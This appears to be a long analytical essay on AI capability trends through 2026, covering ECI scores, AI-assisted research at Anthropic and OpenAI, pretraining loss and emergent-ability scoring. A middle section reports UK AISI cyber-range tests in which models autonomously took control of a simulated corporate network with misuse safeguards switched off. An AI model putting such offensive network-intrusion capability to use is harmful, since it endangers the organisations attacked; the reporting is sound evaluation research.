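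In an update using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. In September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models started about 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, equal to roughly nine months of progress at 6 points a year.

By June 2026 the gap had grown to about 18 points, with the reasoning line at 162 and the non-reasoning line, if extended to that month, at about 144. Only about a quarter of the gap comes from the original jump. With the jump alone, the best model of June 2026 would have scored about 148, between o3-pro and GPT-5, both from mid-2025. Models can only start reasoning once, so most of the gap must have come from things that kept improving afterwards.

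Pairs of closely related models give another estimate of the jump. These are Epoch AI's scores for four of them:

| Ordinary version | ECI | Reasoning version | ECI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | 135.2 | Flash Thinking (January 2025) | 136.2 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 144.8 | 5.7 |
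| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 140.6 | Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 146.1 | 5.5 |

Three of the four differences are close to the 4.7-point jump. The reasoning versions also had extra training, so the differences don't isolate the effect of reasoning. But the differences were no larger in late 2025 than at the start of the year, while both kinds of model improved.

Progress among non-reasoning models may have sped up too. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, the best non-reasoning score barely moved, from 126.2 to 126.5. Over the next year it rose 11 points, to GPT-4.5's 137.6. GPT-4's score is uncertain by about five points, so the first year may not have been so flat. But a single slope of 6 points a year seems to average a slow period and a fast one, and the fast one began before o1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had set a new record in June 2024 without long reasoning. Better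 reinforcement learning or training data could have improved both kinds of model, in which case separating them into reasoning and non-reasoning models overstates how much written reasoning contributed.

### Did progress speed up again in 2026?

Released models showed little sign of a second break by the end of the summer. Each of the four models that set an ECI record in 2026 is within 1.6 points of the trend line, although Epoch AI used those models to fit it. The last of the four, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5 in June. No model in the data had beaten that score by mid-August, when the trend line had reached 164.5.

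OpenAI's own models show a very clear first break and no clear second one:

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 |

OpenAI's models gained 2.6 points in the 14 months before GPT-4o and 14 points in the seven months after it. The pace was about 11.5 points a year from o1 to GPT-5 and 12 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. The 12-point figure depends a lot on the starting point. GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5 three months later, and measuring from GPT-5.1 instead gives over 17 points a year. The data end before GPT-6 Astra.

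Time horizons don't show a second break either. *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, and METR's new suite gave 3.6 months in November, though its tasks were different. Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee cautioned that this could be noise. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noted that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was close to the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. The slowdown predicted in the post for 2026 or 2027 hasn't appeared yet.

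The strongest evidence for a second break comes from inside Anthropic. METR spent about 11 weeks there, from mid-August to late October, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It saw internal data, interviewed staff, and published its findings on 5 November. The main result, quoted by newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), is that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI, called the AECI, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated a speed-up of about two times on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

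METR's estimate includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. This could explain why Epoch AI's data show no second break, because the public had seen only part of the progress by August and Epoch AI's line follows the whole industry.

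Anthropic was also catching up with the industry. On Epoch AI's scores, its released models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and about 22 points a year from Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5. Its progress therefore sped up by a factor of 1.7, even without the unreleased models. But Sonnet 4.5 was five points below the industry's trend line, and Fable 5 was half a point above it. A company can close such a gap faster than the frontier moves, and its pace may slow again once it is in the lead.

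METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the removals, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions. Those conclusions therefore deserve some weight, but outsiders have to take much of the argument for them on trust.

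### Was Mythos Preview a step or a point on the line?

Anthropic had fitted a line to the scores of its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, and it rose about 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released the same month, was only 1.0 point above it, within the usual error. Because Opus 4.7 wasn't Anthropic's strongest model, its score doesn't measure how fast the company's record was rising. The score is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's research hadn't sped up, although some readers took it as a sign of that.

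One model above the trend line could be a fluke. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggests that it could also result from an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which may mean it was about five times larger. If so, Anthropic brought some future progress forward and couldn't repeat such an increase at the same rate.

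The podcaster Dwarkesh argued in April that Mythos could look like a jump in capability without being unusually intelligent. Earlier models could find single weaknesses in a program. Mythos could combine five of them into a working attack, which fails if any one is missing. If a model finds each weakness 40% of the time, it finds all five about 1% of the time. Raising the rate for each weakness to 80% raises the rate for all five to 33%. That would be a capability jump in hacking even if overall ability improved steadily, though it can't explain the 5.8 points on a general index.

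Later models are the best test of whether Mythos was a one-off jump or part of a faster trend, because the gap above the old trend should keep growing only if the pace has increased. Mowshowitz concedes that the released models alone fit a single jump at Mythos followed by the usual pace. But adding the newer internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, so the gap was probably still growing in the autumn. Mythos therefore looks more like an early part of a faster trend, at least for Anthropic.

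### Money and AI-assisted research

Faster growth in spending could have sped up progress. Todd calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. Such steady growth in computing power can't by itself explain a break from the earlier trend.

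A change in how companies use their computing power might explain the faster progress. If total computing power grows 2.5-fold in a year while reinforcement learning's share of it rises from 1% to 10%, the computing power used for reinforcement learning grows 25-fold. That growth has to slow once the share is large. Popst argues on the Alignment Forum that recent progress may be a temporary acceleration of this kind, as companies scale up expensive methods from very low levels. This is a good explanation for 2024 and 2025, but it works less well for Anthropic in 2026, because METR was confident that the acceleration there did not come from faster growth in training compute.

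METR instead attributes most of Anthropic's current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but says other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own views, had reached a similar conclusion in July. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and in each economic model he tried, coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumed the new code was as good and concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

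Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures. Those who used its best internal model reported being 12 times as productive, on average. If benchmark progress only doubled, either they overestimated their productivity or most of the extra work didn't improve the models. Experiments also need computing power, which faster coding doesn't provide.

Separating AI's contribution from everything else requires estimates of how much human researchers and computing power contributed. METR (2026) noted in July that this sort of evidence also arrives late, because it appears only once a model has the new capabilities. Popst points out that the ECI sped up at least 18 months before AI helped researchers much with their coding, so AI-assisted research can't have caused the first break, even if it caused the second.

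Money and AI researchers improve a model indirectly, through something like better reinforcement learning or a better base model. Pretraining loss can help identify which of these improved the model.

### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Researchers measure the result by testing the model on text it hasn't seen. They take the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities to get the loss. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%.

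In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models on its own code. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. Pachocki says that a chain of thought greatly increases what a model can do but does not reduce its loss. The measure therefore leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning and chains of thought, which set reasoning models apart.

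Kaplan also compared OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's capability scores. The Chinese news site behind IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the numbers:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose 22 points while the loss hardly changed. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a better base model than o3 but no long reasoning, and it scored 12 points lower. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. These comparisons are some of the best evidence that the first break came from what happened after pretraining.

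Pretraining had stalled partly because companies didn't have enough chips for another hundredfold increase in scale and had found cheaper ways to improve their models, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an October 2025 article in Transformer. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Researchers at Epoch AI expected pretraining compute to grow again with GPT-6.

In 2026 the loss began to fall quickly. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had a loss close to GPT-4's 0.91. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol's was about 0.82, and a later model reached about 0.76. METR calculated in November that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Pachocki attributes the faster decline mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent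 models.

Longer reasoning can't produce a fall like this, because the model writes no reasoning during the measurement. The base models must have improved. If their earlier gains are a guide, the newest models should also do better when they have to answer at once, as GPT-6 Astra did in the tests without written reasoning. Pachocki says his team had been giving models open mathematics problems for over a year, and the groundbreaking results started when they moved to the model with a loss of about 0.76. That model surely also had newer reinforcement learning, so the timing alone doesn't prove that pretraining was responsible.

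The measurement has weaknesses too. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the chart is partly an artifact, and that OpenAI had little unseen text to test on. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change may have hidden some progress before 2025 and made the later fall look steeper. The change can't explain a fall between models that use the same tokens.

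It is harder to explain why OpenAI's ECI scores didn't break from their trend when the loss fell so fast. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the ECI rose by 10 points. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the loss fell about three times as far, but the ECI rose by only 8 points, close to the usual pace for reasoning models. The lower loss on OpenAI's code may overstate the general improvement. Or reinforcement learning may have been adding less than before while better base models kept the trend going, in which case the source of OpenAI's gains changed in 2026 even though its ECI trend stayed steady.

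Better base models and longer reasoning also help each other. Pachocki says that OpenAI began training models to reason because GPT-4 was already good enough to use a chain of thought productively. Part of the benefit of better pretraining may therefore appear only when a model can reason before answering. According to IT之家, Kaplan acknowledges that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

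## Tasks that went from never solved to usually solved

A single task can go from never solved to almost always solved between one model and the next, even when average scores rise steadily. The clearest recent example is a hacking test.

### A hardened company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated computer network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's earlier simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, had weaknesses planted along a route for the attacker to follow. Zero Energy has no such route and is much better protected. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it.

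The model starts on a computer connected to the network, with no login details and no internet access, and has to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. The times and costs below come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and the run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

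| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. Its true success rate is therefore probably above 76%, at the 95% confidence level, which makes the step from Sol to GPT-6 Astra a capability jump on this task. The step to GPT-6.2 Astra is a skill gain, since the newer model does the same job in about a third of the time.

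The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders, and one standard Windows defence was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so its failed prediction was about a harder test than the one the models took. However, Help Net Security reports that AISI thinks better scaffolds or bigger budgets could improve the results further.

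Breaking into a network requires tools and repeated action, and the runs were long. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run cost about $50, which would be about 22 million tokens at the same price per token. That is nearly nine times the 2.5 million tokens that AISI allows for each of its shorter hacking tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed the same test, though, so being able to act repeatedly wasn't enough. Sol may have been able to do every part of the job but made too many mistakes. Results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, make that less likely. It compares the same two models on other hacking tests, where the gains were large but gradual. Average success on Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests rose from 27% to 59%. If errors compound independently, that rise means Sol's error rate was about 2.5 times GPT-6 Astra's. At that error rate, Sol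 should have completed Zero Energy in about half of its runs, even if Astra's true success rate is only 76%. Sol would then fail five runs in a row about 3% of the time.

This calculation is rough because the two tests contain different work, an average over scenarios mixes easy and hard ones, and press accounts don't give the number of attempts Sol had. But the result fits a case from the theory of long tasks, in which a single very hard step blocks nearly every run. This explanation also fits AISI's report that both Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Sol may have been unable to do that research, even if it worked steadily.

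### Partial progress on an earlier range

Zero Energy has no planted route, so there is no ready-made list of steps for giving Sol partial credit. The Last Ones, AISI's range from the token-budget experiments, has a planted route of 32 steps that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, released two months later, completed an average of 22 and finished in 3 of its 10 attempts.

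About four-fifths of the improvement in Mythos's average step count over Opus 4.6 came from the three runs that completed the whole task. Mythos completed about 220 steps over its ten runs, and those three account for 96 of them. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, hardly more than Opus 4.6. The average step count is supposed to be a smoother measure of progress than the success rate, but it rose mostly because a few runs got past whatever had stopped the others.

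It's harder to tell what stopped them. AISI's later comparison of open-weight models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, cautions that a model may stall because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it can't keep up planning and execution for so long. Some runs also reach the token limit.

GPT-5.5's results give a little evidence for the second explanation. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it solved the institute's six longest single hacking tasks on every attempt, although one required lifting the usual token limit. Each of these tasks would take an expert at least eight hours. Yet GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts. A model can apparently be very reliable on separate long tasks and still fail most of the time when it has to link many stages across a network, unless The Last Ones needs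 some skill that the six tasks don't test.

AISI also tested a later checkpoint (saved version of the weights) of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the first version, and finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10, where the first version had never succeeded. AISI concludes that notable capability jumps don't always need a new model release. However, with ten attempts each, two equally capable versions would show a rise at least as large as the one on The Last Ones nearly one time in five. The Cooling Tower result is more interesting because no model had finished that range before.

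### Open problems in mathematics

A model can, in principle, write a proof without tools or outside information, so mathematics is a better place to look for the effect of long reasoning alone.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, sets six problems that each require a written proof. Scientific American reported in 2025 that AI systems had failed spectacularly at such problems until that year. Then an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six in two sessions of four and a half hours. It had no internet, external tools or code, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold*. The model therefore had to do all its work in its own text, but it was also a new model with new training, so longer reasoning may not explain the whole jump in capability.

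In February 2026, OpenAI tested a model on First Proof, a set of ten research questions that people had solved without publishing the solutions. OpenAI later judged at least five of the model's ten proofs likely to be correct, and withdrew its initial confidence in a sixth. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* describes the effort as a sprint with a lot of human prompting, which OpenAI soon believed it could replace with a simple prompting strategy.

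By August, an internal version of Astra had solved ten problems on which the main result had not changed for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find all ten solutions at about $2,000, or $200 each, close to the cost of one Zero Energy run. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts. After that, the model wrote each argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A proof checker therefore doesn't seem to have guided the search, although it would be the most obvious tool for it.

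The October release was much larger. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts that solve or make progress on 372 of those problems. Most of the manuscripts came from one fixed procedure that used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The exceptions include one of the best-known results, which rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in a region where mathematicians had been unable to. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent.

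A single prompt means that nobody steered the model once it had started. An agent can still take hundreds of actions after one prompt, perhaps running programs to test a conjecture on small cases, and the press accounts don't list the tools this model had. So the October results are good evidence that models now need less human guidance than in February, but poor evidence on whether they need tools. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but not how the model found it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that even the single-prompt account should count as unverified until other people can run the model.

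OpenAI did publish the prompt for an earlier proof, and Sutherland told Scientific American that most of it was aimed at getting the model "to actually put in the effort needed". If much of the difficulty was getting the model to keep working, then long reasoning mattered a great deal in that case.

Models still do not usually solve open problems. The 372 are about 9% of the problems OpenAI posed. The true success rate may be somewhat higher, because International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the company published only the results it judged significant enough. Even so, the model probably made no important progress on most of the list.

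There is also no baseline from an earlier model. Mathematicians had failed to solve these problems, but that doesn't show that the previous model would have failed too. Sutherland expects more supposedly hard problems to turn out to have easy solutions, because a problem's reputation discourages people from working on it. GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved some of the 372 given the same prompt and three hours. Hundreds of results at once make a real jump likely, but running an older model on the same 4,000 problems would be a much better test than counting how many years each one had been open.

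### How scoring can create a jump

Researchers had argued about sudden jumps in ability well before agents could attack networks. In 2022, Wei and colleagues gave arithmetic as one example. Small versions of GPT-3 got almost nothing right on three-digit addition and two-digit multiplication, but accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion weights. They also cited chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its steps. It worked no better than asking for the answer directly until models reached about 100 billion weights.

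Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that the scoring rule produces many of these jumps. If an answer counts only when every token is right, steady improvement on each token turns into a sudden rise on the whole answer, because of the way small errors compound. Suppose five models of increasing size each have to give a ten-digit answer:

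| Model | Average digits right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 out of 10 | 0.6% |
| B | 7 out of 10 | 3% |
| C | 8 out of 10 | 11% |
| D | 9 out of 10 | 35% |
| E | 9.9 out of 10 | 90% |

The middle column rises by about one digit at a time. In the right-hand column, the same answers make the ability look absent in models A and B and present in D and E. A small test is even more misleading. On 50 questions, model A has a 74% chance of getting none right, so it would probably appear to have no ability, even though it would get about 60 right on a test of 10,000.

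Schaeffer and colleagues checked both effects on four versions of GPT-3. When they counted wrong tokens instead of fully correct answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they still required the whole answer to be right but used many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the abilities that people had labelled emergent appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also created a sudden jump on purpose by taking small image-compression models that improved smoothly and counting a picture as a success only if its error fell below a chosen cut-off.

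Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual gains. They found that even among models too small to answer correctly, larger ones gave the right answers more probability. But they thought scoring was an incomplete explanation, because it doesn't account for why the individual steps of a solution become better than chance, and because some jumps occur on multiple-choice tests, which don't require long answers.

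Accuracy on a multiple-choice question is still all-or-nothing, so researchers also measured the probabilities a model gives the options. The Brier score squares the gap between each option's probability and its correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A model that gives the right option 40% can therefore score better than one that gives it 30%, even if both pick a wrong option. When Schaeffer and colleagues applied the Brier score to Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reported the opposite result a year later. On two multiple-choice exams, the Brier score of models in training stayed flat until pretraining loss fell below a threshold, as accuracy did. The two studies used different tasks and plotted performance against different things, model size in the first and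 loss in the second, so both can be right.

Another complication is luck in training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models on addition many times, changing only the random starting point. The results fell into clusters of success and failure, even on a continuous measure of error. A company that trains one large model might land in either cluster, and its new ability would look sudden for a reason unrelated to scoring. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that scoring explains some but not all reported jumps.

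Tasks with several steps are closer to the cases from 2026. For *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025), Son, Ko and Choi wrote questions about Korean holidays, calendars and ages that take five to seven steps to answer. Models below a certain amount of training compute scored almost zero, and those above it improved sharply. They then fitted a straight line to the weaker models' accuracy at each step, and it correctly predicted the stronger models' accuracy on every step except the last. Son, Ko and Choi attribute the jump to accumulated errors. That is plausible, though the second-to-last step should then have looked nearly as sudden as the last, and it didn't.

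### When the whole task has to work

The jump is still real for anyone who needs the whole task done, such as a software repair that has to pass every test. If the ten-digit answer is an account number, model E is useful and model B is useless, even if the improvement between them is gradual.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, also notes that people usually care about the all-or-nothing result, and that it isn't clear anyone can predict it from the smoother measure. Researchers may also pick the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump. On The Last Ones, for example, models before Mythos Preview completed about half the steps on average. That average gave no indication that a model that got a little further would sometimes finish.

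Partial success is worth more in some jobs than in others. A report with nine good sections out of ten is nearly finished. An attacker who completes 18 of 32 steps may already have done some damage without taking over the network, so a defender should track how many steps are completed as well as how many runs succeed in full.

### Which tasks people hear about

News coverage favors sudden successes over tasks on which the same models improved gradually or still fail. On Irregular's tests of real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra raised the success rate on the medium challenges from 15% to 30%, and neither it nor Sol solved any of the hardest. When OpenAI published its ten solutions in August, Willison (2026) noted that it hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success. The October release gave that number, which lets readers calculate the 9% figure.

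If enough hard tests are in use, each new release will pass a few that earlier models failed, even if progress is steady. This objection applies less to Zero Energy than to most cases, because AISI chose the test and made its prediction before it knew the result. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes the institute as saying that the range "was solved the first time we used it". But the prediction was a judgment about one test, and experts who design a hard test may well overestimate how long it will stay unsolved.

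Sol and Astra also differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate one cause. Astra's gains over GPT-5.5 without written reasoning suggest that it is better at individual steps. It may also be better at long reasoning, using tools or recovering from mistakes, and all of these would help it through a 40-hour attack. Separating these effects would require runs in which Astra must act without first writing any reasoning, or in which Sol gets help with the one stage that blocks it. AISI's next version of Zero Energy will partly provide the second kind of test. According to Mathur, it will have one starting position outside the network and one inside, so a model that can't get in can still be tested inside.

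## How well long tasks go in real work

People pick hacking ranges and famous maths problems as tests because they are hard. AI companies also have records of the ordinary jobs their own researchers give to coding agents every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, estimates how many of those jobs the agents finished without help.

Unaided success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These look more like skill gains than capability jumps, since even 13% is well above "almost never", but there could be jumps on particular kinds of job that the averages don't show.

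### How OpenAI counted a success

OpenAI had explained its method in a September report also called *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

Those exclusions could change the success rate a lot. Suppose agents clearly finish 35 tasks and clearly fail 65, and another 50 have no clear outcome. The published rate would be 35%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 23% to 57%.

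The September success rates also included tasks where a researcher had stepped in. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. The November rates are for agents working alone, and OpenAI had updated its method in between, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable. If the same proportion of successes still needed help in October, agents and researchers together would have finished more than 70% of the longer tasks.

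Also in September, OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's definition of an intern includes human direction, which helps explain why this sounds far better than 35% on tasks of up to eight hours.

### Some kinds of work go much better than others

The Russian technology site ixbt.com gives two of the rates below, for technical questions and training environments, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The other three are from OpenAI's summary.

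| Kind of work | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference systems, which run finished models | 25% |

In October, results were 11 percentage points lower on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on two-to-four-hour ones. The gap between the best and worst kinds of work in the table is 54 points. Some of that gap may come from length, since writing inference code probably takes longer than checking on a training run. But it fits METR's finding that GPT-5 always solved some tasks and never solved others of about the same length.

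Rates differ less between broader categories. Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure between August and October.

The agents did even less of the deciding about what to do. In September, very little of the text they produced was high-level planning. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reported that pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. That had started to change with GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but only worked well after Codex suggested a modification. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas.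 Newsroom America reported that models were also weaker on METR's judgment tasks than on coding.

### Did the agents improve, or did the work change?

OpenAI warns that some of the rise may come from changes in what researchers delegate. This effect could be as large as the whole reported gain. For example, an agent might succeed at 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of inference coding jobs, and never improve at either. If monitoring grew from a fifth of its work to three-fifths, and the rest was inference coding, its average success rate would rise from 36% to 57%.

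There is some evidence of a shift in that direction. In January, agents spent most of their tokens on research and infrastructure code. By August they were doing more of everything, but OpenAI singled out the growth in technical help and monitoring, which have the two highest success rates in the table. These token counts cover tasks of every length, so the mix may not have changed among tasks of two to eight hours.

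A shift toward harder tasks could also hide progress. OpenAI says researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer work. When a model improves, people give it jobs they wouldn't have trusted to the old one, and some of those will fail. Sorting tasks by length corrects for only part of this, because two four-hour jobs can differ greatly in difficulty.

Researchers also probably avoid delegating many jobs that they expect an agent to ruin, so the 46% is likely higher than the rate agents would get on a random sample of OpenAI's research work.

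### Google DeepMind's figures

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI wrote most of Google's production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

These findings are consistent, because a model can write every line of a change that a person has planned and corrected. But the remaining 12% isn't a success rate and shouldn't be compared with OpenAI's 46%. An engineer may step in when the agent would have succeeded alone, or because they enjoy that part of the job. Many code changes are also much smaller than a two-hour task.

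### Naam's argument against the benchmark charts

Google also published success rates by task length for a single period. In November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam used them alongside OpenAI's in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work. By his calculation, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

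For the benchmark side of the comparison, he used a rule of thumb that a five-point gain on the ECI doubles a model's 80% time horizon on METR's tasks. The resulting horizons are roughly nine hours, which is 33 times OpenAI's figure, and six hours, which is 41 times Google's. By his numbers, the original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very fast progress, overestimates real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

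Part of this gap comes from extrapolation. The latest measured value on the chart Naam shows is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Using that value instead makes the gaps about 15-fold for OpenAI and 27-fold for Google. This understates the gaps, since the October models were better than the best public model of April, but it shows how much their size depends on the rule of thumb.

Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figure upward before comparing it, to account for failures that aren't really the agent's fault, such as when a researcher asks for something ambiguous or impossible, or when a tool is broken. He describes only the OpenAI number as adjusted, so 16 minutes against nine is not a fair comparison of the two companies' agents.

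OpenAI's two success rates for October can be used to check roughly how much such adjustments matter. METR's S-shaped curve has two adjustable numbers, so two success rates are enough to fix it if each group of tasks is represented by its geometric midpoint (2.8 hours for one group and 5.7 hours for the other). If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, dividing each rate by 0.9 gives the success rate on the rest.

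| Share of tasks assumed impossible | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |

The adjustment matters a good deal, but even the bottom row differs from the nine-hour extrapolation by a factor of 12, so Naam seems to be right that his overall conclusion holds despite it. The 80% column is much less reliable than the 50% column because it extends the curve far below the two-hour tasks the curve came from. The top row also reaches 16 minutes with no adjustment, whereas Naam had to raise OpenAI's figure to reach it. Agents probably fail more short tasks than the curve predicts, as one would expect if some requests go wrong regardless of length.

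The 50% lengths also differ. Kinniment and colleagues estimate a 50% length of about a working week for frontier models on METR's new tasks, roughly 18 times the 2.2 hours in the table.

Naam also claims that real task lengths are growing too slowly to catch up. He finds that OpenAI's figure at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Applying the same rough method to OpenAI's March rates gives task lengths of about 51 minutes at 50% success and 13 minutes at 80%. After March, the 50% length doubled about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's new suite, while the 80% length barely changed.

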